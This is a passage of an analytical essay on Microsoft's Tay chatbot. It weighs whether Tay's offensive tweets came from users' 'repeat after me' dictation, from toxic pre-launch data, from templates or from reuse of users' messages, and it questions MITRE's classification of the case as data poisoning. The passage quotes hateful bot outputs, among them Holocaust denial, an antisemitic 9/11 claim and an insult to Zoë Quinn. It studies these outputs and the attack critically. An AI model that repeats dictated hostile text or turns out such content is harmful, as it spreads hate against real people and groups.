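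Lost evidence could easily explain why a handful of cases left no trace, but it could not easily explain hundreds. As a rough calculation, assume that half of the messages Tay learned from were public, and that someone copied half of the replies that used them before Microsoft deleted those replies. Both the message and the reply would then survive in a quarter of cases. If Tay reused hostile text five times, there is about a 24 percent chance that no complete pair survived. If it did so 20 times, the chance is below 1 percent. The fractions are guesses, and someone would also have had to notice that the message and the reply matched, which is hard if Tay cut up sentences or changed a few words. The missing trace is still a fairly strong objection to the idea that users' abuse spread widely through Tay's replies, but a weak objection to the idea that it sometimes did.

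Several people at the time wished that Tay could explain its own tweets. In MIT Technology Review, Kristian Hammond hoped Tay would come back and answer questions from the public, giving the source of each tweet. In a conversation between bot makers on the website Autostraddle, Darius imagined Tay adding a note to its tweets about how it had learned to say them.

How hard it would have been to trace a reply to its source depends on Tay's design. Scherer warned that it may not be easy to find out where an AI system learned something, since it can take in more data than any person could sift through. This is a serious problem for a neural network that composes its own sentences, because training mixes the influence of millions of examples, but a much smaller one for a bot that stores whole replies, since the software can record the date and origin of each. If Tay stored whole replies and Microsoft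 kept such records, an engineer could have traced the reply about the Holocaust to a user, a website or a member of staff by looking up a single entry.

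## The view that Tay's training data was already toxic

Stephen Merity, a machine-learning researcher, argued that Microsoft had built much of the hateful language into Tay before the public could write to it. In *TayAndYou*, posted on his blog Smerity no later than 26 March 2016, he called the bot "toxic before human contact". He thought many of the offensive tweets were sentences from Tay's pre-launch data.

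### Merity's argument

Merity noted that chatbots had imitated conversation for decades by reusing text that people had fed into them, and that Microsoft had given no details of any new technique in Tay. One of Tay's replies seemed witty to him until he noticed that it duplicated a response from a month earlier. He predicted that anyone who analysed the replies that got the most attention, whether for being clever or offensive, would probably find that most were "almost exact repeats from the past".

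If Merity was right, those replies could have been the same even if Tay had ignored everything its users wrote. He therefore thought it "entirely possible" that Tay did no online learning. He did not claim to have shown this, and his criticism of Microsoft did not depend on it, since he thought bad source text would have spoiled the bot either way.

Merity accepted that users had dictated some tweets. He called the repeat command a "trivial attack vector" and thought the same of the photo captions, which he said came from a small number of stock lines. His explanation therefore applies only to tweets that users did not dictate. Exploring Possibility Space, which blamed the repeat command for the worst of Tay's output, recommended his post as a good analysis of an additional problem.

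He complained that the media preferred the story that the internet had turned Tay toxic. His own account is in a sense a version of that story, because people on the internet had presumably written much of the old text too. But they had written it to each other, and Microsoft had chosen to collect it, so his account shifts some of the blame from the trolls to the company.

### From a Markov chain to a neural network

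Merity's oldest example was Mark V. Shaney, a program that posted on the Usenet discussion forums in 1984. Many readers took it for a strange man with occasional flashes of wisdom. One of its sentences was "I spent an interesting evening recently with a grain of salt."

The program used a Markov chain, which chooses each word according to how often it followed the previous few words in a collection of text. After "once upon a", for example, it will usually choose "time". To see how this leads to copying, suppose that the whole collection consists of three sentences:

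- pineapple ruins every pizza
- rain ruins every picnic
- rain ruins every wedding

A chain that looks back one word and starts with "pineapple" has to continue with "ruins" and then "every". Three words follow "every" in the collection, once each, so they are equally likely and the chain copies the first sentence a third of the time. Otherwise it writes "pineapple ruins every picnic" or "pineapple ruins every wedding", which nobody had written before.

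A chain that uses the previous three words copies more. Only "pizza" follows "pineapple ruins every", so this chain reproduces the original sentence every time. A larger collection would give it more choices, but a long or unusual run of words often has only one continuation.

Neither chain can use a word that is missing from its text. If Microsoft had built Tay this way and removed every sentence that mentioned Hitler, as Merity thought it should have, Tay could not have brought him up by itself.

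Merity guessed that Tay resembled a neural network from Google rather than a Markov chain. Vinyals and Le (2015) had described the network in *A Neural Conversational Model*. It reads a message one word at a time and condenses it into a long list of numbers. It then writes a reply one word at a time, calculating at each step how probable every word in its vocabulary is, given the message and the reply so far.

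The training program gives the network a real message and the real reply to it, then adjusts the network's weights to make each word of that reply more probable. Vinyals and Le trained one version on 62 million sentences of film subtitles, treating each sentence as a reply to the one before. They trained another on conversations from a computer helpdesk. When a user told the helpdesk version that he was using Linux, it still responded with a question about whether he had Windows XP or Windows 7, presumably because so many people in the training conversations used one of them.

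The film version became known for its answers to philosophical questions. When asked about the purpose of existence, it replied "to find out what happens when we get to the planet earth". Merity dismissed such answers as "in essence movie quotes" that journalists had mistaken for thought.

Vinyals and Le disagreed, at least in part. They wrote that the network "does not simply look up for an answer", and reported that most of the questions they printed did not appear in the training data. They did not say whether the answers did. The network could have answered a new question with a line from a film, so their evidence doesn't refute Merity's description, though he did not trace any of the answers to a film.

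### What an exact duplicate suggests about the software

Merity's example fits a retrieval chatbot better than the kind of network he had in mind. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Short Text Conversation* (Ji, Lu and Li, 2014) describes a simple retrieval bot that drew its replies from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter. In tests, the bot's first choice of reply was suitable about 64 percent of the time.

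One of their examples is a post by someone spending a first day in Hawaii, watching the sunset with a big glass of wine. A friend comments, "Please take me with you next time!" The program could send the same comment to a stranger who writes about a first evening in Greece, and it would seem friendly and apt. Another friend, who knows the trip is for a conference, asks when the traveller's talk will be. That question would still be fluent if the program sent it to the stranger in Greece, but it would make no sense.

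A retrieval bot copies old text every time it answers, so a month-old joke in its replies needs no special explanation, whereas a neural network would have to reconstruct the joke word by word. Tay's wit also suggests retrieval. Vinyals and Le admitted that their neural network gave only short, simple and sometimes unsatisfying answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to grade replies for XiaoIce, 22 percent of the retrieved replies earned the top mark, compared with 6 percent of those from a neural generator newer than anything Microsoft could have put into Tay.

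A neural network can still memorize a reply, which researchers call overfitting. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, using a simple network of the same general type as Vinyals and Le's. They added 10 secret exchanges, each with a five-word message and a five-word reply, to 10,000 exchanges from technical-support chats. After enough training, the network answered the secret messages correctly almost every time. It did worse when the secrets consisted of words from the chats.

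Merity's duplicate does not rule out a neural network, so Merity may have been right about Tay's data and wrong about its software. But 10,000 exchanges are very few compared with 62 million sentences, and a network is much less likely to memorise one joke among millions of sentences unless many people have repeated it.

The anonymous commenter on Exploring Possibility Space who called Tay a search engine was also describing something like retrieval. Russell Thomas replied that he could believe this, but suggested the technology might be closer to autocomplete, which predicts the next words much as a Markov chain does. The comment is unverified, and even if the commenter was on the early team, they might not have known the final design.

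Bailey (2016), in *Tay and the Dangers of Artificial Stupidity*, offers a slightly different version of the argument from training data. Bailey writes that if someone asks Tay whether a woman should work in technology, it really answers the question of how people most commonly reply. If it has seen only replies from "sexist jerks", a sexist reply is the correct answer to that question. This could explain offensive clichés, but it doesn't explain Merity's example well, since a witty reply is rarely the most common one. Bailey also doesn't separate replies that Tay had seen before its release from those it might have seen on the day of its release.

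### How much one match proves

Merity published one match, which is weak support for a claim about "many" of the worst tweets. He did not say how many replies he had checked before he found it. If only one in 20 of Tay's replies was a copy, someone who checked 20 would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one copy.

The match was also for a joke, and the offensive replies could have come from somewhere else. For example, Tay's developers might have taken jokes from Twitter while its remarks about Hitler came from users. Merity grouped clever and offensive replies together because he assumed the same software had produced both. That assumption is reasonable, but the repeat command is an exception.

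The joke's date does not show when Tay received it, either. Someone who had seen it on Twitter in February could have sent it to Tay on the morning of 23 March, and Tay could then have repeated it to someone else if it learned from conversations as they happened. A member of Microsoft's editorial staff could also have borrowed it. Most likely, though, Microsoft had collected it with the rest of its public data, which the company said was Tay's main source. The example is decent evidence that Tay sometimes reused old text, but much weaker evidence about where the hatred came from.

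### Hostile replies without hostile users

The argument is stronger for replies that users did not dictate. When a user asks a neutral question and gets a fluent, hostile answer, someone must usually have written something similar before. A large collection of public conversation is bound to contain such answers, already fluent because people wrote them, so the bot could produce one without trolls having taught it to.

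To measure how much hostile text an ordinary dataset contains, Henderson and colleagues ran an automatic detector over several million messages from Twitter conversations. It classed 0.63 percent as hate speech and another 3.63 percent as offensive language. They then trained two neural chatbots, HRED and VHRED, on the same conversations and ran the detector over their replies. Each bot wrote one set of replies by searching for the most probable sentence and another by choosing words at random in proportion to their probability.

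The last column of this table applies each share to the 96,000 tweets that Tay sent.

| Text | Classed as hate speech | Same share of 96,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter conversations | 0.63% | about 600 |
| HRED, random draw | 0.65% | about 620 |
| VHRED, random draw | 0.47% | about 450 |
| VHRED, most probable | 0.06% | about 60 |
| HRED, most probable | 0.01% | about 10 |

A bot as hateful as ordinary Twitter conversation would thus have posted hundreds of hateful tweets in 16 hours, even without provocation. Tay's users did try to provoke it, and questions about Jews or Hitler would bring up the worst parts of the data far more often than small talk would. Merity similarly wrote that, with so many tweets, people were nearly certain to find any insulting reply Tay could give.

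The figures are only a rough guide to Tay. The detector made mistakes, and at first classed the programming phrase "killing a process" as hate speech. The bots that chose the most probable sentence also produced much less hate speech than their training data contained, so hateful data does not always lead to equally hateful replies.

Before anything went wrong, Microsoft said its developers had cleaned and filtered Tay's data. The company knew how to look for abuse. When it designed XiaoIce's character, according to Zhou and colleagues, it sorted millions of users by whether their conversations contained things like swearing or bullying. If Tay's developers removed nine-tenths of the hate speech from data like Henderson's, the equivalent of 600 hateful tweets would fall to 60, which would still have been enough for a scandal.

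Some replies may not have been hostile when people first wrote them. Tay's answer about the Holocaust, "It was made up", is what anyone might write when a friend asks about a false rumour. A retrieval chatbot that mistakenly matched the two questions could have produced Holocaust denial from innocent data. In that case Tay's data was not toxic, and more careful cleaning would not have helped.

Henderson and colleagues state as fact that the slurs Tay posted "had been present in the content Tay was trained on". Their remark adds no support for Merity's view, because they traced no tweet to its source and cite only Neff and Nagy's study of Tay's users, which did not examine the software. They cite that study again later, in a warning about systems that learn "in real time as they interact with users". Their measurements are still useful evidence of how Twitter data can affect a chatbot.

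### A search of older tweets

In principle, a researcher could easily test Merity's prediction by collecting the offensive replies that users had not dictated to Tay and searching for the wording of each in tweets posted before 23 March 2016. If the wording of most replies turned up, Merity would be largely right, and the popular explanation would lose the tweets that best support it.

Longer matches are better evidence in such a search. Thousands of people must have tweeted "it was made up" before Tay did, so finding those words in an old tweet would not show where Tay got them. A match of 12 words with the same spelling mistake would be hard to explain as coincidence. The researcher should also check the message the old tweet was answering. If it resembled the question Tay received, that would suggest a retrieval chatbot had stored the two together.

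Tay's harmless replies would provide a useful comparison. Suppose 60 percent of them matched older tweets and only 10 percent of offensive replies of similar length did. Tay would then have relied heavily on old text, as Merity thought, but most of its offensive replies would probably have had another source. If the two shares were about the same, there would be little reason to think the offensive replies came from a different source than the harmless ones.

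Finding no matches would be harder to interpret. Microsoft never named the sites it used, so the original might be on a forum rather than Twitter. Its author might also have deleted it. And if Merity was right that Tay composed its replies with a neural network, hateful training data could have shaped a sentence that nobody ever posted.

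## What the surviving tweets show

Most of Tay's replies are gone, so they can't be traced to their sources. Microsoft deleted many of the worst on 24 March 2016 and made the account private a week later. Copies that other people had made by then show that users did not dictate every offensive tweet, but there are too few copies to show what share users dictated.

### What is left of 96,000 tweets

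The usual figure for the number of Tay's tweets, more than 96,000, comes from reports published on 24 March. The Verge and MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) both give it, probably because both publications took it from Tay's Twitter profile. Neff and Nagy put the total at about 93,000 a month later. Either number would be ample for a proper study if the tweets were available.

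People began asking for Tay's tweets almost at once. On the evening of 24 March, Durusau (2016) asked in *AI Masters Go, Twitter, Not So Much (Log from @TayandYou?)* whether anyone had a complete log, and nobody answered. The next day an editor on *Talk:Tay (chatbot)* (2016), the discussion page for Wikipedia's article on Tay, thought a complete transcript probably did not exist. He reported that Microsoft seemed to have deleted every offensive tweet the media had covered. The one off-colour tweet he could still find was mild, and he suspected it was a more or less random string of words.

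The most thorough search on record began three weeks later, when Lisa Heinz, a doctoral student who wanted to study Tay's "meltdown", wrote to a mailing list for internet researchers (Heinz, 2016, *TayTweets Dataset?*). She had not set up her own collection software in time. Stuart Shulman, whose company helped academics buy old tweets, looked for the tweets on her behalf. He found none by Tay from 23 and 24 March, but about 122,000 by other people that mentioned it.

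Shulman supposed that Microsoft had deleted everything, but his tool could not access private accounts, so his result of zero does not prove it. Another member of the list pointed Heinz to copies of Tay's page in the Internet Archive, which start on 24 March and lack much of the data Twitter normally supplied with each tweet. Heinz also received a link to an album of screenshots, which she thought was probably the most comprehensive collection so far. She had already warned that screenshots and news articles would be skewed towards the most inflammatory tweets.

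Access to the 122,000 messages would have cost about $100, and Heinz thought them less valuable without Tay's side of the conversation. They may still be the best evidence of dictation, because users typed the repeat command. A researcher could count public attempts at dictation by finding every message containing "repeat after me" and reading what the same user sent next, which would normally be the text that Tay posted. Nobody seems to have published such a count. The messages could also help to detect when Tay reused a user's phrase, since the original may be among them if the user taught it to Tay in public.

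The count would probably be too low. Shulman's tool left out tweets people deleted. A contributor to Wikipedia's discussion who had joined in the trolling wrote that Twitter later banned the account involved. The 122,000 messages also exclude everything people sent to Tay privately, and include many from people who were only talking about the bot.

One file of Tay's tweets, Honkware's *TayAITweets*, can be downloaded from Hugging Face, a site where people share data for machine learning. The file has between 1,000 and 10,000 entries, so it could hold at most about a tenth of Tay's output. Its description is 28 bytes long, roughly enough to state the licence but not to explain who collected the tweets or how they chose them. Even a genuine list of Tay's tweets would be of limited use here without the messages Tay was answering.

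Press reports often omit those messages too. Ingram printed a tweet that begins "Bush did 9/11 and Hitler would have done a better job", but not what came before it. JTA's *Microsoft pulls tweeting robot after it expresses admiration for Hitler* (2016) printed the same tweet and another that praised Hitler. It credited both to the International Business Times, so it adds no independent evidence about whether a user had dictated the words.

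The harmless tweets are also poorly preserved, because few people bothered to save them. In one that Snopes preserved, dated 24 March and so probably from late in Tay's run, Tay tells a user to "Take a whiff!" of a fantastic piece of art that "smells of inspiration". Tay could evidently still produce its ordinary chatter after trolls had, according to the popular account, corrupted it.

### What the estimates are worth

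Several people looked at Tay's tweets while some were still online and estimated how many of the offensive tweets users had dictated. None of them published a count or explained how they made their estimate.

Davi Ottenheimer made the boldest estimate, writing in flyingpenguin, "Of the tens of thousands I analyzed it was almost always dictation". It is unclear what he was counting. He can hardly have meant that users dictated nearly all of Tay's tweets, because every dictated tweet came with another in which Tay agreed to repeat something. Tay sent roughly 24,000 tweets in the four hours or so after the earliest known use of the repeat command, so users could have dictated about 12,000 at most in that time, even if nobody had talked to Tay about anything else.

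He is unlikely to have meant tens of thousands of offensive tweets either, because even 20,000 would have been a fifth of everything Tay posted. Most likely he looked through tens of thousands of tweets of all kinds and concluded that users had dictated nearly all the offensive ones. If so, the important number is how many offensive tweets he found, and he did not give it.

Ottenheimer also didn't explain how he went through so many threads. At ten seconds each, 20,000 threads would take about 55 hours, and he published within days, while Microsoft was deleting the evidence. He may have used software to search for the phrase "repeat after me", which would be sensible but would find the dictated tweets and miss the others. He posted some of Tay's conversations on Twitter and described them as a "small non-random sample". His impression still has some value, since he works in security and was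 reading whole threads when most people saw only screenshots.

After "searching through" Tay's tweets, The Verge attributed "many of the bot's nastiest utterances" to copying. The article was online by 6:50 a.m. New York time on 24 March, less than seven hours after Tay stopped. Its author cannot have read 96,000 tweets in that time. "Many" could mean a third of the nastiest tweets or nearly all of them.

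The Guardian, as quoted in Exploring Possibility Space, wrote that Tay "in most cases was only repeating other users' inflammatory statements". This may cover more than the repeat command, so the estimate may not be comparable with The Verge's, which sounds lower. Tay would also have been repeating inflammatory statements if it echoed a user's opinion back to him without being asked, or passed a remark on to a stranger. In the same sentence, The Guardian also claimed that AI learns from such interactions.

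Business Insider wrote that users had dictated offensive comments in "some — but not all" instances. BuzzFeed News found that users had produced "many of the most glaring examples" with the repeat command. Russell Thomas concluded that the New York Times article merely summarised The Guardian and Business Insider, which would mean it did not check their claims independently.

These estimates differ less than they seem to. If users dictated 70 percent of the offensive tweets, "some but not all", "many" and "most" are all accurate, and only Ottenheimer exaggerated. If they dictated 95 percent, he was right and the others were cautious. The estimates give good reason to think that dictation was common among the tweets that shocked people, but they don't show how common much more precisely than that.

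It is also hard to tell whether the famous tweets overstate or understate how often Tay was repeating dictated text. Users could make a dictated tweet as vile as they liked, so dictated tweets may be over-represented among those that people copied. But trolls had a motive to hide the command, and reporters who wanted to show that Tay had learned something would have looked for examples without it.

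Neff and Nagy analysed 1,000 tweets about Tay, each by a different person, posted from 23 March to 6 April and found through hashtags such as #taytweets. They sorted people's reactions into two themes, Tay as a victim of bad users and Tay as a threat to humanity. They also examined some of Tay's own tweets but did not state how many or classify them by origin, so their article lacks the academic count that would help here.

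### Two shares that are easy to confuse

Measuring how offensive Tay was when nobody was dictating to it would require both a reliable figure for dictation and the total number of offensive tweets. The table below gives four invented cases for a bot that sends 96,000 tweets.

| Share of all tweets that are offensive | Share of offensive tweets that users dictated | Offensive tweets | Dictated | Undictated |
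|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 960 | 950 | 10 |
| 1% | 50% | 960 | 480 | 480 |
| 5% | 90% | 4,800 | 4,320 | 480 |
| 5% | 50% | 4,800 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

If 1 percent of a bot's 96,000 tweets are offensive and users dictated half of those, the bot produced the other 480 itself. A second bot with the same number of tweets would also produce 480 itself if 5 percent were offensive and users dictated 90 percent of those. Someone who knew only the dictated shares might wrongly think the second bot had behaved better.

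The number of offensive tweets that users did not dictate matters most for judging whether Tay learned from its users. At the rate Henderson and colleagues measured, a detector would class about 600 of 96,000 ordinary messages from Twitter conversations as hate speech. A bot built from such data could therefore produce 480 offensive replies without having learned anything from its users. A count of 2,400 would be harder to explain that way, though provocative questions would increase the number of offensive replies.

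Nobody knows which row is closest to Tay. Even if Ottenheimer's "almost always" is correct, as in the first row, there would still be ten undictated tweets, about as many as critics of his view ever cited. A few well-documented undictated tweets therefore refute only the claim that users dictated everything. They are more useful as individual cases, because each gives some indication of where its words came from.

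### Ricky Gervais and the inventor of atheism

The best-documented case is Tay's reply about the comedian Ricky Gervais. A user asked, "is Ricky Gervais an atheist?", and Tay answered "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Verge reproduced the reply with the recipient's account name and the date, 23 March, but not the hour. Thomas then found the thread in Google's stored copy and saw no repeat command before the reply, which rules out dictation about as firmly as the surviving evidence can.

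Accounts of the conversation around this example differ widely. The Guardian, which first picked out the example, called the conversation long and fairly banal, and The Verge quoted "new phone who dis?" as a sample of Tay's side. IEEE Spectrum's retrospective, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, says the user asked "innocently". Ottenheimer, writing in flyingpenguin, called it "an invested attack" but gave no reason. The user asked about a comedian's religion after small talk about a new phone, which does not look like an attempt to get a bot to mention Hitler.

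Thomas thought Tay had filled in a sentence pattern badly. In Exploring Possibility Space he imagined a user asking whether Gervais was a Christian, and Tay replying that he learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. Both sentences have the same frame:

[person] learned [subject] from [founder], the inventor of [belief]

The person and the belief come from the user's question. The software fills the other two blanks with words that often appear near the belief in its text. This works fairly well for Christianity, because it has a founder. Atheism has no founder, so any name would be wrong, and people arguing about atheism online mention Hitler and totalitarian governments often enough for the software to associate them with it. Thomas added that such errors are common, but that people overlook them in short phrases or supply a sensible meaning, much as adults do with small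 children.

His reading explains the sentence's odd logic well, and it doesn't require anyone to have taught Tay anything that day. Staff could have written the frame as a template, and the associations could have come from pre-launch data. The weakness of his reading is that he inferred a pattern from one sentence and made up the second. If the pattern existed, Tay should have used it with other people and beliefs. A search for "the inventor of" in the surviving tweets might find an example.

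A person may also have written the whole sentence before the launch. Gervais often argued about his atheism on Twitter, so there must have been many remarks for Microsoft to collect, and this one could be a parody of such arguments. A retrieval chatbot would then have returned it complete, and Tay's critics would have underrated the joke. Finding the exact sentence in a tweet from before the launch would confirm this.

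Reuse is also possible, but the content makes it less likely. The people from /pol/ were sending Tay praise of Hitler. Someone who calls Hitler the inventor of atheism is usually trying to discredit atheists or mocking people who do. Neither was a favourite theme of the people who attacked Tay.

Know Your Meme claims that Tay reused messages from /pol/ and others and began to raise their themes with people who had not mentioned them, but it gives no example. Of the five well-known tweets examined here, only the Gervais reply is known to fit, because the user had not mentioned Hitler, but its wording does not sound much like /pol/.

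### "It was made up"

The most notorious undictated reply denied the Holocaust. The Washington Times (2016) gives the question as "Did the Holocaust happen?" and the answer as "It was made up". JTA adds that a clapping-hands emoji followed. Neither names the user or gives a time. The Washington Times describes Tay as first replying to what people had told it and then learning to be antisemitic, but it gives no times for its example tweets to support that order.

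Tay did not copy the question, so if the quoted exchange is complete, Tay was not repeating dictated text. The exchange is probably complete, but that is harder to check than with the Gervais thread.

Another reply on the same subject has attracted much less attention. *Microsoft deletes racist and antisemitic tweets from new Twitter bot ‘Tay’* (Jackman, 2016) reports that a different user asked whether Tay thought the Holocaust was a lie, and Tay answered "i don't believe it". Jackman cites this as a sign that Tay's answers were confused. The reply is also ambiguous, since "it" could refer to either the Holocaust or the idea that the Holocaust was a lie.

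Both answers consist of four common words that would suit thousands of other questions. BuzzFeed News' *Racist Twitter Bot Went Awry Due To “Coordinated Effort” By Users* reports an equally general answer from before the launch. When somebody in the closed test asked whether Tay would kill baby Hitler, it replied "of course". The article uses this to illustrate how much Tay changed after a day with the public. But the same reply would have caused a scandal if the tester had asked whether Hitler was right, even with no trolls involved.

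These replies look like the output of a program that selects a common response to a type of question, largely regardless of the subject. In March 2016, an editor on Wikipedia's talk page similarly suggested that Tay's Holocaust reply may have been one string of words it had observed, given in answer to another, and added, "We have no way of knowing." New America thought that Tay could identify "Holocaust" as a noun and draw associations from its material without knowing anything about the event.

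Pre-launch data easily explains all three answers, since people often respond to rumours with "it was made up" and "I don't believe it". A general rule for questions of the form "Did X happen?" could also have produced the first answer. If so, Tay should also have told users that other events, such as the Olympics or their own birthdays, were made up. Nobody has reported such answers, but users would have had little reason to report them.

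The clapping-hands emoji is the best argument for a hostile source, because a Holocaust denier might applaud the claim, while a person correcting a rumour normally wouldn't. If one of Tay's attackers sent it the same words and emoji that day, then Tay was reusing them and the popular account is right about this tweet. But the words could also have come from pre-launch data, such as a denier's tweet from 2014, and Tay used emoji so freely that the software might have added one to almost any reply. Without the time of the tweet or an earlier message with the same wording, it is impossible to tell whether Tay was reusing an attacker's message or drawing on pre-launch data.

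### Two opinions of Caitlyn Jenner

The Verge reports that users who tweeted "Bruce Jenner", Caitlyn Jenner's former name, at Tay got mixed responses. One called her a hero and "a stunning, beautiful woman!" Another was "caitlyn jenner isn't a real woman yet she won woman of the year?" The Verge says users had not asked Tay to repeat either phrase. Its article gives no times and does not identify the users, so it is a good source for the tweets' wording but a weaker source than the cached Gervais thread for what came before them.

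Somebody probably wrote the hostile reply in the autumn of 2015, in response to the news that Glamour magazine had honoured Jenner as one of its women of the year. People argued about the choice at the time, and Microsoft could easily have collected the sentence for Tay over the following months. One of Tay's users could also have brought up the award on 23 March, but the grievance was old by then.

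The question mark also suggests retrieval, because it makes the sentence sound more like an indignant comment on a piece of news than an answer to someone who had merely typed a name. A retrieval chatbot would produce this sort of mismatch when it found an old comment about the right person. The hostile reply probably didn't come from a rule, since Microsoft's staff would hardly have written it. They could have written the admiring one, which is as emphatic as Tay's prepared-sounding replies against Gamergate.

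The order of the two replies would help explain where they came from. If the admiring one came in the morning and the hostile one in the evening, Tay might have picked up the hostility from users. If the hostile one came first, Microsoft's staff might have noticed it and added something better. If Tay alternated between them all day, both were probably stored from the start. The Verge's article is consistent with all three possibilities.

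The same problem affects Tay's remarks about feminism. Within 15 hours, according to The Verge, Tay called it a "cult" and a "cancer" but also posted "i love feminism now". Tay may have copied that last sentence from someone who had changed their mind, so the word "now" doesn't show that Tay had changed its own.

### The insult to Zoë Quinn

Lists of things that Tay came up with by itself often include the tweet that called the game developer Zoë Quinn a "whore", but the evidence for including it is poor. Quinn posted a screenshot of the tweet on 24 March with the comment "Wow it only took them hours to ruin this bot for me", and Ingram reported the tweet from that screenshot. The screenshot is excellent evidence that Tay posted the insult, and Quinn had no reason to crop out a command to make Tay look clever. However, it doesn't include the message Tay was answering, so it doesn't show why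 Tay posted the insult.

A user may therefore have dictated the tweet insulting Quinn. Gamergate's supporters had targeted Quinn for a year and a half, and some of them spent 23 March trying to recruit Tay. The repeat command would have been their easiest way to get a named person and a particular insult into the same sentence. It would have worked even if Microsoft had given Tay a rule against endorsing Gamergate, because the insult did not need to contain the word "Gamergate".

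The other explanations remain possible. Many people had abused Quinn on Twitter since 2014, so a large sample of public tweets could well have included this insult, unless Microsoft's filters removed it. Users could also have sent it to Tay during the day, and Tay could have reused it. A template that attached an insult to whatever name a user supplied is less likely because Microsoft wanted a friendly bot, but a game might have included one.

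New America reports that Tay also took part in the harassment of Anita Sarkeesian, a critic of sexism in video games whom Gamergate's supporters had attacked too. Tay's abuse of two people targeted by the same campaign suggests that the abuse had a common origin. That origin could have been a group of users using the repeat command, the same group talking to Tay normally, or two years of the group's older tweets.

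### "Okay… jews did 9/11"

One user told Tay that "The Jews prolly did 9/11", adding that they were unsure but thought it likely. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Trust* quotes this message and reports that Tay "soon" tweeted "Jews did 9/11". The case study is a secondary source from years later, and it gives neither a time nor the account Tay was addressing. DW's *A racist machine* (2016), published two days after the launch, quotes the tweet as "Okay…jews did 9/11".

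People say "okay" to someone who has just told them something, so the extra word suggests that Tay was probably replying to the user who had made the claim. The rest of the tweet is that user's first sentence without "the" and "prolly". The exchange contains no repeat command, which would have made Tay copy the whole message, including the user's doubts.

A template explains this best. The software could take the main claim from a user's message, drop the small words and put "Okay…" in front, much as Eliza put "Suppose" in front of Parry's sentence in 1972. Such a reply is simple to produce and makes a bot seem attentive. The same template could just as easily produce "Okay… pineapple ruins every pizza", and the software would not need to store the claim afterwards.

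The reply could be a sign of learning if Tay worked like some older chatbots, which let users teach them facts. A bot of that kind might well confirm a new fact by repeating it after "okay". If Tay had stored the claim, it should have given the same answer to another user who asked who was behind the attacks. No such exchange has come to light. The tweet that blamed Bush doesn't show that Tay stored the claim, because it names a different culprit and its prompt is missing.

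The phrase could have been in Tay's pre-launch data, since the conspiracy theory is much older than Tay, but the message Tay had just received contained the same words, so there is little need to look for an older source. The reply would count as reuse only if Tay had sent it to somebody else, in which case it would be the closest thing to a trace that anyone has found. Snopes wrote that Tay had proved "beyond the shadow of a doubt" that it could learn something, but a bot can agree with the last person who spoke to it without having learned anything.

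The table shows whether each of the four explanations fits each of the five tweets. "Can't tell" means that the surviving evidence gives no good reason to accept or reject the explanation.

| Tweet | Dictation | Rule or template | Pre-launch data | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gervais and Hitler | No; the thread has no repeat command | Plausible, if Thomas's pattern existed | Plausible, as a whole sentence or as the source of the associations | Possible, but unlike what Tay's attackers were sending |
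| "It was made up" | No, if the quoted exchange is complete | Possible | Plausible | Can't tell |
| Jenner "isn't a real woman" | No, according to The Verge | Unlikely | Most likely | Can't tell without the times |
| Insult to Zoë Quinn | Can't tell; the prompt is missing | Unlikely | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| "Okay… jews did 9/11" | Unlikely; Tay changed the wording | Most likely | Possible, but unnecessary | Only if Tay sent it to a different user |

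## Whether Tay was a case of data poisoning

Security researchers commonly present Tay as a case of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a system by tampering with the data it learns from. The surviving tweets don't show that this happened, so the claim needs other evidence. Its most detailed version is in a catalogue of attacks that Microsoft helped to start, so that version might draw on the company's internal knowledge of Tay.

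### The "Tay Poisoning" entry

In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with help from 11 other organisations. The matrix charted the ways people attack machine-learning (ML) systems and came with case studies. Microsoft thought companies needed one because 25 of the 28 businesses it had surveyed lacked the right tools to protect such systems. VentureBeat's *Microsoft and MITRE release framework to help fend off adversarial AI attacks* already listed "the Microsoft Tay poisoning" among the well-known attacks.

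The matrix's *Case Studies Page* originally covered Tay in only a few lines. It stated that Tay used its conversations as training data, that "average users of Twitter" had coordinated to exploit this, and that Tay's training data "was poisoned" as a result. It did not mention the repeat command.

The matrix later became MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), an online catalogue whose full name is Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. In the 2026 version, MITRE divides the Tay case into four steps:

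1. The attackers reached Tay by sending it messages on Twitter.
2. They took advantage of a feedback loop, because Tay used those messages as training data.
3. They used the repeat command to "skew Tay's dataset" towards racist and offensive language.
4. Tay learned the language and repeated it, unprompted, to "innocent users".

The third step is much more specific than the 2020 version, and is essentially the theory that Russell Thomas published in 2016 and withdrew the same day. MITRE also now blames "4chan Users" instead of average Twitter users, although a Twitter user seems to have found the command before anyone posted it on 4chan.

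MITRE classifies the third step as "persistence", its category for techniques that let an attacker keep a foothold in a system. Poisoning belongs in that category, but nobody has shown that a dictated sentence affected Tay after Tay posted it.

### Whether Microsoft's part gives it authority

MITRE lists Microsoft as the reporter of the incident, which is the best reason to take the entry seriously, because only Microsoft had Tay's code and complete logs. In 2020, Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* also reported that the company had "mined its experience with the Tay chatbot" for the matrix. In its announcement, Microsoft promised attack methods that it and MITRE had "vetted to be effective against production ML systems". But vetting a method is different from vetting a case history, and the announcement did not mention Tay.

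MITRE's entry contains no count of poisoned messages, no example of a dictated sentence that Tay later reused, and nothing else that outsiders didn't already know. It would probably include some such detail if Microsoft's staff had consulted the logs. Its four references are all public: Peter Lee's 2016 apology, IEEE Spectrum's 2019 retrospective, and entries in two similar catalogues, the AI Vulnerability Database and the AI Incident Database.

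The second of these, AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*, is a collection of 28 documents, mostly press articles. MITRE also cites two of them separately, Lee's apology and the IEEE Spectrum article. The collection also includes the articles in which The Verge and Business Insider attributed some of the offensive tweets to the repeat command, without claiming that Tay had stored what it repeated.

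Lee's apology doesn't support the entry's third step, since he mentioned neither the repeat command nor any training on users' messages. The fourth step probably comes from IEEE Spectrum, because MITRE's phrases "internalization" and "unpromptedly repeated" closely follow the magazine's wording. The magazine's example was the Gervais reply, which nobody has traced to a troll.

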